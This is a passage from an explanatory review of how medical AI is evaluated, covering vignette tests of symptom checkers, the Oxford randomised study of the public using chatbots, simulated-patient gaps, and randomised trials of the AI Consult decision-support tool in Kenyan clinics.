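The first researcher would recommend A and the second B, both with correct arithmetic. If e is the share of easy cases, A scores 0.9e + 0.3(1 − e) and B scores 0.75e + 0.5(1 − e), so A scores higher when more than about 57% of the cases are easy. To know which checker is better for the public, a researcher has to know what share of the public's cases are easy. Semigran's equal thirds were a convenient choice, and nobody had measured such a mix among users.

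### Cases in users' own words

Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, took their cases from people who were wondering whether to see a doctor. They collected two weeks of posts, 8,794 in all, from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where doctors answer medical questions. Then they drew posts at random until they had 45 that met their criteria, with quotas so that each type of symptom appeared about as often as it does among users of a real symptom checker. They corrected typing errors and converted units but otherwise left the wording unchanged. Two doctors decided how urgent each case was.

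Two students without medical training entered the cases into 12 checkers. The researchers also gave the cases to five language models and 198 laypeople, and compared the results with those on Semigran's vignettes. The last row below is an imaginary tool that tells everyone to see a doctor but not urgently:

| Correct triage | Semigran's vignettes | Vignettes from Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom checkers | 48.9% | 67.8% |
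| Language models | 57.8% | 67.6% |
| Laypeople | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| "See a doctor, not urgently" for everyone | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The checkers and language models scored higher, which is surprising if textbook cases are supposed to be unrealistically easy. But the imaginary tool, which advises everyone to see a doctor, does almost as well as either of them. The paper's percentages for each level of urgency fit a set of 2 emergencies, 30 non-urgent cases and 13 self-care cases, so that advice is right for 30 of the 45. As with the tool that called nobody ill in the German rheumatology trial, a rule that ignores the patient can score well.

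The language models came close to following that rule. They got 95% of the non-urgent cases right but only 6% of the self-care cases. If their accuracy at each level of urgency had stayed the same as on Semigran's vignettes, the new mix of cases alone would have raised their overall score from 57.8% to 67.0%, which is nearly all of the improvement.

The same calculation for the checkers gives only 52%, so most of their improvement must have another cause. Perhaps the Reddit cases were easier for them. The scoring rule may also have raised their scores, because a checker got credit if either of the two students received the correct advice. Two emergencies are far too few to show how well anything recognises emergencies.

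The ranking of the checkers changed. Drugs.com fell from first place to seventh and Ada from second to sixth, while NHS 111, the British health service's checker, rose from eighth to joint first. An organisation choosing a checker for the public would therefore have chosen differently depending on the cases.

The Reddit cases are more realistic, but they represent only some users. The researchers excluded posts with too little detail to judge, and vague complaints are probably common in real use. People with crushing chest pain are also unlikely to post on a forum and wait for a reply.

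Kopka and Feufel included this way of selecting cases in their 2026 framework for testing checkers. They also recommend that at least two people enter every case, choose "not sure" when the vignette doesn't give the answer, and use the most common result. They compare vignette tests to the laboratory stage of drug development. A checker that does well should then be tested in studies where people make the decisions themselves, as Oxford researchers have done with chatbots, and finally in clinical trials.

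*Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (Seidel, Steiger and colleagues, November 2026) describes a much larger source, the 3.2 million triage assessments that Germany's medical on-call service recorded in one year. The researchers sampled 50,000 of these and used software to sort them into groups of similar cases. They kept 514 groups, which covered 96.8% of the sample, and created one typical case for each. They included small groups if every case in them was an emergency, because random sampling would tend to miss those. A language model then turned the typical cases into readable text.

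Each vignette is weighted by the number of assessments in its group. If a checker failed a vignette that stood for 500 of the 50,000 assessments, that would correspond to about 1% of callers. An ordinary audit cannot give such an estimate. Women are still overrepresented, and doctors still need to review the cases. Seidel and colleagues aimed to build the vignettes, not to test checkers on them. The cases also come from answers to a fixed set of questions, so their wording is tidier than that of the Reddit posts.

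*Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (2025) tested a symptom checker on real cases chosen because incorrect triage had led to a report to the authorities. The checker was right in 91% of them. This is encouraging because the original triage had failed in every case, but doctors entered the data with the whole record in front of them.

### What users do with the advice

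Even a realistic vignette can't show whether people follow the advice. *User-Initiated Symptom Assessment With an Electronic Symptom Checker*, a plan for a validation study, cites research in which about three in four of nearly 500 users followed a checker's recommendation, whatever its urgency. But following the advice helps only if it is better than what people would have done anyway.

*Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage* compared a checker's advice with the decisions of 581 Canadians who had come to an emergency department or a family practice. The advice was correct for 73% of patients and potentially harmful for 2–3%. The checker advised unnecessary hospital visits for 27% of the emergency department patients and 7% of the family practice patients. The patients had already decided where to go, so the study could not measure whether the checker would have changed their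 decision.

Ada's own researchers came a little closer to measuring behaviour in *Patients' Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment*. Patients used the app in the waiting room of a British practice, and the study looked at how using it at home might have changed their intention to visit. It did not count visits, and the researchers left the safety of such changes to later work. Ceney and colleagues mention the "potential impact on service utilisation" in their title, but they inferred this impact from the answers to 50 vignettes.

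Such inferences are unreliable because whether a checker appears to reduce the health service's work or add to it depends on the choice of vignettes. A rough calculation for 1,000 users with the same mix of problems as the Reddit cases, 289 of whom need no doctor, assumes that three in four follow the checker and the rest do what they would have done without it. For the Reddit cases that needed only self-care, checkers recommended it in 46.8% and laypeople chose it in 34.6%, which gives about 26 fewer unnecessary visits per 1,000 users. On Semigran's cases, the figures were 31.7% and 46.7%, which gives about 32 more.

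Evidence is lacking on how symptom checkers affect people at home. None of the studies that Wallace and Riboli-Sasco reviewed gave a checker to some people and not to others, and then counted their visits to doctors, delays in treatment or resulting harm. Both reviews searched for studies of accuracy, so they could have missed such a trial, but *Online Symptom Checkers* (Painter, 2022) also describes the effects on patients' behaviour and on health systems as unclear. The Berlin trial did randomise access to Ada, but only among people who had already come for care. Use has grown quickly. According to Riboli-Sasco, the NHS 111 website alone had 7.5 million visits in the first ten months of 2020.

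## The Oxford randomised study of the public using chatbots

In a vignette test, the program gets a doctor's summary of the patient. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave such summaries to members of the public instead and asked most of them to consult a chatbot based on a large language model (LLM) as if the illness were their own. The Oxford-led team compared the chatbot users' conclusions with those of people who had no chatbot. The study therefore covers three steps that a retrospective test omits or assumes: whether users enter the right facts, whether the aid answers correctly on those facts, and whether users accept the answer.

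### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about fairly common conditions, ranging from a cold and hay fever to gallstones, a blood clot in the lungs and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each scenario until all three agreed on the best of five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Each scenario addresses the reader as the patient and includes details the reader doesn't need. In one, a 20-year-old engineering student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema, and the text also describes his studies and medical history.

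Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario could indicate. The researchers merged the four lists into a key of relevant conditions. For the headache scenario, the key includes subarachnoid haemorrhage, meningitis and cluster headache. The doctors thought of the intended condition in all ten cases, so the texts contained enough information for a trained reader.

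The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS site. Each person worked through at most two scenarios, and recruitment continued until every group had given 600 responses.

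Participants answered two questions about each scenario: which health service they needed, and which medical conditions they had considered in deciding. The choice of service was correct if it matched the choice of the three doctors. The answer about conditions was correct if it included at least one from the key. Software matched the conditions to the key, allowing for misspellings. When the researchers scored 200 answers by hand, they found that the software had missed only two correct answers and accepted two wrong ones, which suggests that few people lost points for using everyday words.

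The researchers published their design and analysis plan in advance, so they could not choose a convenient outcome afterwards. They later added the tests of the models without human users to explain their findings.

### Where the correct answers got lost

For these later tests, the researchers gave each model the full text of every scenario 60 times and asked the same two questions. They also searched the participants' conversations for conditions the models had mentioned.

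| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer contains one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the correct disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the correct disposition | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

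On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but in about 69% of conversations with people. This drop of roughly 26 percentage points occurred because a person was now describing the problem. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the person's final answer.

Command R+ scored lowest of the three models on the written scenarios alone and highest in conversation with users, though its lead in conversation could be due to chance. But its users named the fewest relevant conditions. Llama 3 scored highest on the written scenarios but had no advantage with users.

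The second loss is more surprising, because the participants had the right answer on their screens, along with wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' key. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the key. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so the participants' own judgement added very little.

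The control group did better. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the three chatbot groups together. Odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers, so this does not mean 1.76 times as many correct answers. Suppose that 33% of the chatbot users' answers were correct, which fits the published limit of 34.5%:

chatbot users' odds = 0.33 / 0.67 ≈ 0.49

control group's odds = 0.49 × 1.76 ≈ 0.87

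control group's share = 0.87 / 1.87 ≈ 46%

People in the control group, who had a search engine, got this right a little less than half the time, while people with a chatbot got it right about a third of the time. The control group was also more likely to name a dangerous "red flag" condition.

Part of the fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% is the difference between top-1 and top-5 accuracy, because the two figures are based on lists of different lengths. Wrong entries were not penalised, so a longer list had a better chance of including a correct condition. Bean and colleagues point out that with 1.33 conditions per answer, participants almost had to be right first time. A chatbot asked for every relevant condition will usually list several. If each entry had an independent 40% chance of being on the key, a single entry would score 40% and a list of five would score 92%. The comparison with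 the control group is sounder, because people wrote the answers in both groups.

None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in how often they chose the correct disposition. Across all four groups, 43.0% of responses were correct, compared with 20% for random guessing. With 600 responses per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of about five percentage points in either direction. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

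On their own, the models were worse at choosing a disposition (where to seek care) than at naming conditions. They chose the correct disposition in 56.3% of cases on average, so even if every participant had given the models every detail and followed their advice, the result would have risen by only about 13 points. In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford laboratory behind the study, explains that the AI "has the medical knowledge" but people struggle to get useful advice from it. That is a fair summary of the results for naming conditions, but it overstates how well these models judge where to seek care. That judgement matters more to a patient, since someone who goes to the right place can get the diagnosis there.

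### What people typed and what they got back

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed. In seven of these, the participant mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but in the other nine the model had only the incomplete first account. One person with the gallstones scenario did not mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that point to gallstones.

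Several participants narrowed the conversation by asking mainly closed questions, such as whether stress could be causing the symptoms. One person seems to have held back information to test whether the chatbot could answer correctly without it. Two trusted the chatbot as they might trust a person, one of them because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The models also made mistakes. Twice a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. Twice a model focused on one term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. In one conversation, a model recommended that a participant in Britain call part of an American phone number and also the Australian emergency number. Participants sometimes recovered from such errors. One person with the kidney stone scenario corrected Llama 3 after it misinterpreted the symptoms,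 and reached the correct conclusion.

The most widely reported example concerns two people with the headache scenario who sent GPT-4o very similar messages. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and correctly advised the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues' transcripts show that both people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the person told to seek emergency care mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly.

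Sudden onset is an important sign of a haemorrhage, so the difference in answers is less arbitrary than it first appears. But Lumley (2026), a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, notes in the comment *Medical chatbots* that a stiff neck is also a warning sign, and that knowing what to ask a non-specialist is an important part of a doctor's training. The first person's message was alarming enough for a doctor to ask how the headache had started. Meningitis, which was also on the key, is an emergency too and can cause the same three symptoms.

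### Why exam questions and simulated patients did not predict the results

Developers often support claims about medical chatbots with scores on licensing exam questions. Bean and colleagues gave the three models 236 such questions about the conditions in the study's scenarios. The models mostly reached the human pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model on the same condition. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered the matching scenario correctly.

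Some of this mismatch may be noise, because the researchers had only six questions on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage. A more basic reason to expect it is that an exam question supplies the relevant facts in medical language, along with a short list of answers that includes the right one. The user doesn't have to work out what to mention or choose among the chatbot's suggestions, which are the two steps where the Oxford participants went wrong.

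Simulated patients should be a better substitute for real users because they at least hold a conversation. A developer has one language model play the patient and talk to the model under test, which is much cheaper than recruiting 1,298 people. The Oxford researchers used GPT-4o as the patient and instructed it to pretend to have no medical knowledge, use simple words and keep its messages short. They ran ten conversations for each model and scenario, 300 in all.

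| | Simulated patients | Real participants with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition in the final answer | 60.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Correct disposition | 57.3% | Under 44.2% |

The simulated patients lost some of the correct answers, as real people did, but far fewer. They also did not find the same scenarios hard, so a developer could not correct for their higher scores. The researchers fitted a line to predict the participants' score on each scenario from the simulated patients' score. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario ten points easier for simulated patients was also ten points easier for people. For dispositions, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores did not help predict which illnesses people would fail to recognise.

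One reason is that the simulated patients varied less than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated conversations led to the correct disposition or none did. Real people's results were mixed because some left out the sudden onset and others mentioned it. A simulated patient also has the whole scenario in its instructions and no reason to be impatient or suspicious.

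*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, a 2026 paper, reports a similar bias in simulations of customer service users. AI agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, who volunteered more details and put up with the agent's mistakes. Changing a booking differs from describing a headache, but simulation makes both tasks easier by removing the problem of incomplete information.

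### Acted illnesses and a control group with the internet

The most obvious objection to the study is that the participants were not ill. They were paid £2.25 each and would suffer no harm if they chose wrongly. A person with a real headache knows how it started without having to remember a text, can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, and has a strong reason to read the reply carefully. This suggests that real patients would do better. But the participants had a clear account in which doctors had included the relevant facts, and a real patient may not have noticed those facts. Bean and colleagues also point out that their participants did not feel the fear or urgency of a real emergency.

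Participants in all four groups were acting, so acting cannot easily explain why the chatbot users did worse than the control group. It could do so only if it hindered people more when they talked to a chatbot than when they searched the web. That is possible, because a search needs only a few words, while a chatbot may ask about something the participant would have to invent.

The control group could use the internet, so the study does not compare a chatbot with no help at all, but it is the right comparison for someone choosing between a chatbot and a search engine. The result depends on how good the alternative is. British participants could use the NHS website, which is free and written for the public, and people in countries without such a site might gain more from a chatbot. Search engines have also changed since the study. They rarely showed AI-generated summaries in the autumn of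 2024, but a control group recruited now would probably read some.

Technical problems are a smaller concern. The researchers replaced 98 participants because the models failed to respond to them, and the 101 people who dropped out partway through were spread fairly evenly across the groups. Some failures may have stayed in the data, however. In the 2026 paper *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, two raters assessed twelve of the longer conversations for communication skills. In one instance, a model did not respond, and one rater took this for a technical fault while the other considered it "hostile".

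On a web page about the study, Bean and colleagues write that "people are better off not using chatbots". The paper supports this only for naming a condition, with the three models and ten scenarios tested, because the groups did equally well at deciding where to seek care. Participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done worse at naming conditions and no better at deciding where to seek care.

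The scenarios also covered only common illnesses, which people may recognise without help. Bean and colleagues accept that rare diseases could give a different result, and some evidence for this comes from users with medical training. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, found that 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4% without. For granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease, 85.3% of the students with the model made the correct diagnosis and none of the others did. Medical students can tell which findings matter and whether a suggestion makes sense, so the trial cannot show that patients would benefit in the same way.

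### Whether newer models have closed the gap

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were already becoming outdated when the paper appeared, and as of December 2026 they are several generations behind. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether the people using them would do better too.

The old models already named conditions almost as well as possible when they had the full scenario, so more medical knowledge would probably add little. A newer model could help by asking better questions. If better questions raised the share of conversations in which a relevant condition came up from 69% to 95%, and people still included about half of those conditions in their final answers, about 46% of the answers would contain a relevant condition. That is roughly what the control group achieved with a search engine. To do better, a chatbot would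 also have to present its answer so that people recognise and remember it.

The best evidence on asking questions comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study that invited Fitbit app users to describe their symptoms to agents built on Gemini models. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people did so, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one of five versions of the agent. The first was Gemini 2.0 Flash with only an instruction to stick to health topics, so the user led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot. Two versions asked the questions that medical students learn to ask, such as when the problem started and how severe it is. The last two chose their own questions but had to continue for a minimum number of turns.

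All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the user-led one, by about 28% on average. Their first five suggestions included the reference diagnosis in 77.5% of cases when the model asked the standard questions and 72.1% when it asked its own, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers can therefore do something about incomplete messages like those of the Oxford participants, and a fixed list of questions may be enough.

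Breda and colleagues, however, measured what the AI suggested, not what people concluded or did. Their study had no group without AI. The reference diagnosis was whatever participants said a clinician had told them, and only 1,228 of the 13,917 reported one. Some already had their diagnosis when they started, and people who know their diagnosis may describe their symptoms in a way that fits it. The researchers also report that the AI's lists were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, but those clinicians could not ask their own questions, so the comparison is weak evidence about normal consultations.

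*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a randomised trial in which laypeople decided where to seek care before and after using a tool. The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with a symptom checker but stayed about the same with a language model. The symptom checker may have helped more because it asks its questions in order and ends with one clear recommendation. The researchers had picked a high-performing checker, so an average one might not have done as well.

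In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a general practitioner from the Oxford team responds to the objection that the models are out of date by arguing that studies of triage with newer versions suggest "the same problems remain". The best-known of these studies, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reports that OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, a 2026 reply, points out that this figure rests on 33 of 64 responses to variants of only four written cases, which covered two conditions. The test did not involve users, so even a reliable figure could not show whether people now get more out of a chatbot.

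The October 2026 paper *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* analysed 15,555 real health conversations from four countries in the Global South, where a chatbot is more likely to replace a doctor. Raters who scored the responses in isolation judged about one in five conversations high-risk, and between 33% and 48% of those about symptoms or managing a condition. The high-risk share rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The rise does not necessarily mean that the advice got worse, because people may bring more serious problems to a model they trust more. The ratings also do not show what users did next.

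Other recent studies with real patients measured different things. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, an October 2026 study offered to 5,960 American adults, compared an ordinary chatbot with agents that took people through fixed steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Users of the agents more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. These results are users' impressions, and in the Berlin trial of Ada's app, impressions were more favourable than the measured effect. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, a March 2026 study in a primary care clinic, also asked patients to rate the chatbot on qualities such as politeness and trustworthiness.

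None of these 2026 studies gave a current chatbot to one group of the public and left another to its usual sources, so they cannot show whether the gap the Oxford team measured has narrowed. The closest follow-up took place in China, with models from early 2025. According to a registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2025), researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology planned to have 6,360 adults each read one of 48 short cases, and completed the trial in July 2025. Participants first gave a diagnosis and chose a level of care on their own, then used either a DeepSeek model or a search engine and answered again. Comparing the two answers shows how much each tool changes a person's mind, which the Oxford design could not do. The researchers also tested 33 doctors, and the models on their own, on the same cases. The record, last updated in November 2025, contains no results.

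In that trial, the researchers excluded people who finished implausibly fast, but set the limit at three minutes for the search group and six minutes for the DeepSeek group. Someone who took five minutes would be counted in the search group but excluded from the DeepSeek group. If quick users are also careless, this rule would leave the DeepSeek group with more careful people and make the model look more helpful than it was.

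## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The Oxford participants had to decide what to tell a chatbot, and many left out important facts. AI Consult avoids this problem by reading what a clinician has already written. It is part of the electronic medical record at Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Researchers have tested it on patients whose clinicians could see its advice, so the two main studies come closer than any retrospective test to testing whether correct answers lead to healthier patients.

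### How the alerts work

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's supervised internship. Whenever the officer finishes one of five parts of the record (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication), AI Consult sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford study. Its instructions include Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of when to raise an alarm. The answer usually comes back within a few seconds, in one of three colours:

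- Green means that the model found no problem.
- Yellow marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red marks a serious concern and opens a window that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

A red alert might warn that the notes do not justify an antibiotic. The officer can then change the prescription or keep it.

An earlier version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The later version starts automatically but still relies on clinicians' notes.

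### Fewer errors in the notes

In early 2025 Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to the automatic version. For the other half, the software ran without showing its output. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups. It reports 39,849 visits in total, but its group sizes add up to 39,579.

The researchers drew a random sample of 5,666 visits and gave the notes to 108 doctors, who did not know that the study was about an AI tool. The doctors scored four aspects of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. These are the results for the main period of the study, from March 1 to April 18. The error rates follow, to within rounding, from the published reductions:

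| Aspect of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The doctors rated only a sample of the visits, although TIME reported that the tool reduced errors "among 20,000 patient visits". OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the doctors and employed seven of the 18 authors.

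The 16% and 13% reductions reflect both the software and Penda's efforts to get clinicians to use it. During February, when clinicians had the tool but little encouragement to use it, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were 6% and 4%, and both could be due to chance. Penda then showed each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues, and appointed experienced users to help the others.

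Error ratings are an indirect measure of patients' health, and in this study the two were only loosely related. The doctors found an error in more than half of the treatment plans made without the tool. But when Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 4.3% of those seen without the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those seen with it. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Most people with a cough or a fever recover even if their treatment plan is poor, so avoiding errors in such plans can improve their recovery only slightly.

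### The randomised trial

A separate team then ran a larger test of how such a tool affects patients' health, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). They randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without an almost identical tool. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients and included 9,347 in the main analysis. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study.

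The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, decided which reported events counted. A summary of the study plan, PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), had already named return visits and emergency care as the outcomes to reduce, so the researchers did not choose them after seeing the results.

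| | With the tool | Without the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Hospitalisation or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |
| Correct antibiotic decision in patients with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |

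None of these differences is statistically significant. For treatment failure, the interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The group with the tool had eight more treatment failures than the group without it, which gives a raw odds ratio of 1.08. The adjusted odds ratio is 0.77, which suggests fewer failures with the tool. Both figures can be right because the two groups of patients were spread very differently across the clinics.

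Chance decided which clinicians got the tool, and clinicians differ in where they work and how many patients they see. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at the clinics where most patients were in the tool group, that group will have more failures even if the tool helps. Two invented clinics show how:

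| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The failure rate at each clinic is a quarter lower with the tool, but in the combined row it is higher with the tool because most patients in the tool group went to clinic A, where more treatments fail. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

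The trial's statistical model compares like with like by giving each clinic and each clinician their own baseline:

log odds of failure = a + b × (1 with the tool, 0 without) + clinician's baseline + clinic's baseline

The adjusted odds ratio is e to the power of b. The baselines for clinicians also matter, because without them one busy clinician with many failures could distort a group's total. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release outcome data within a year of publication, which should let others see how much of the change comes from clinics and how much from individual clinicians.

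The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it accounts for how the researchers assigned the tool. But the trial had only 196 failures among 103 clinicians, about two each, which left little data for estimating each clinician's baseline. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. This description leaves out that the tool group had more failures.

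The researchers also estimated the tool's effect in each clinic, and it appeared to help in 14 of the 16. This is weaker support than it sounds, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so when the average shows a benefit, most of the clinic estimates will too.

The researchers could not reach 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the other, which adds a small uncertainty. People who are in hospital or have died are harder to reach by phone, so the tool group may have had a few more unrecorded failures.

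### Clinicians' response to red alerts

The expert panel checked 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, about 92% in total. They rated it as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 cases.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about the advice was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Partial adherence is hard to interpret, since a clinician might add a missing temperature to the notes but keep an unnecessary antibiotic. Still, the clinicians evidently left much sound advice unused.

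Coaching can reduce how often clinicians leave red alerts unresolved. In the rollout study, clinicians with and without the tool at first ended 35–40% of visits with a red alert unresolved. For those without it, this counts the alerts that the software would have shown. After Penda's coaching campaign, the share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. In the trial, the researchers added no incentives to follow the advice because they wanted to test the tool in ordinary use.

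Visit times also suggest that clinicians engaged less with the tool in the trial than in the rollout study. In the rollout study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. In the trial, it took 11 minutes in both groups. This is weak evidence, because the two studies may have measured time differently.

Following more of the advice would also mean following some that is wrong. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a separate study by Agweyu and others, reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when Penda still used the earlier version. Clinicians had left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases. The model had given actively harmful advice in 115 cases, and in 67 of these (58%) the advice appeared in the final notes.

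The alerts also miss errors. In the rollout study, doctors judged that there was a treatment error in 68% of the visits that ended with a red alert for treatment and in 34% of those that ended with a green one. A green alert therefore doesn't reliably mean that the treatment was right.

### Better care or better notes

In the trial, the expert panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool were more likely to receive higher ratings for their diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), their treatment plan (1.71) and the completeness of their notes (1.68). All three differences are statistically significant. For example, if 60% of diagnoses made without the tool were rated appropriate, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean that about 72% of those made with it were.

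According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the raters did not know which clinicians had used the tool. This prevents open favouritism, but the raters could judge only the written record. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and in the trial they could copy its suggestions into the record. If two clinicians examine a child's chest in the same way and give the same care, the one who records the examination after an alert gets a good rating and the one who writes nothing down gets a poor one.

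Two results from the rollout study suggest that some of the improvement was of this kind. By the end of the study, notes written with the tool had a median length of 600 characters, against 490 for notes written without it. Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the notes, and GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. The researchers suggest that the difference may have arisen because the notes had already been through a similar model.

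The doctors also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. When two of them rated the same visit, kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29, not far above chance. Random disagreement usually makes differences between groups look smaller, so it cannot explain why the tool group looked better, though a shared preference for fuller notes could.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested the question more directly at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers examined patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after advice from a language model. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patients, then judged the original and revised plans without being told which was which. For 59 patients, academic doctors also judged the plans, using only the records.

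| Who judged the plans | Plans with an error, before the advice | Change after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who had seen the patients (450 patients) | 64% | −0.9 percentage points, could be chance |
| The same physicians, 59 selected patients | 93% | −3.6 points, could be chance |
| Academic doctors reading the records of those 59 | 63% | −15.8 points, significant |

The academics saw a clear improvement, while the physicians who had met the patients saw little or none. Most of the gap seems to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the advice led to more treatment. The academics may have been right about the long-term benefit, or the physicians may have known that the treatment would not work for these patients. The 59 cases were also unusual, because the researchers picked patients whose plans had looked especially harmful or had changed a lot. The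 study therefore shows that people reviewing notes can reach a different verdict from physicians who met the patients, but it does not prove the reviewers wrong.

The Nigerian team could check the advice against laboratory tests, which did not depend on anyone's opinion. The advice led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infections, and only one of each came back positive. It also led them to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. Even so, the health workers said in 95% of cases that the advice had helped them provide better care.

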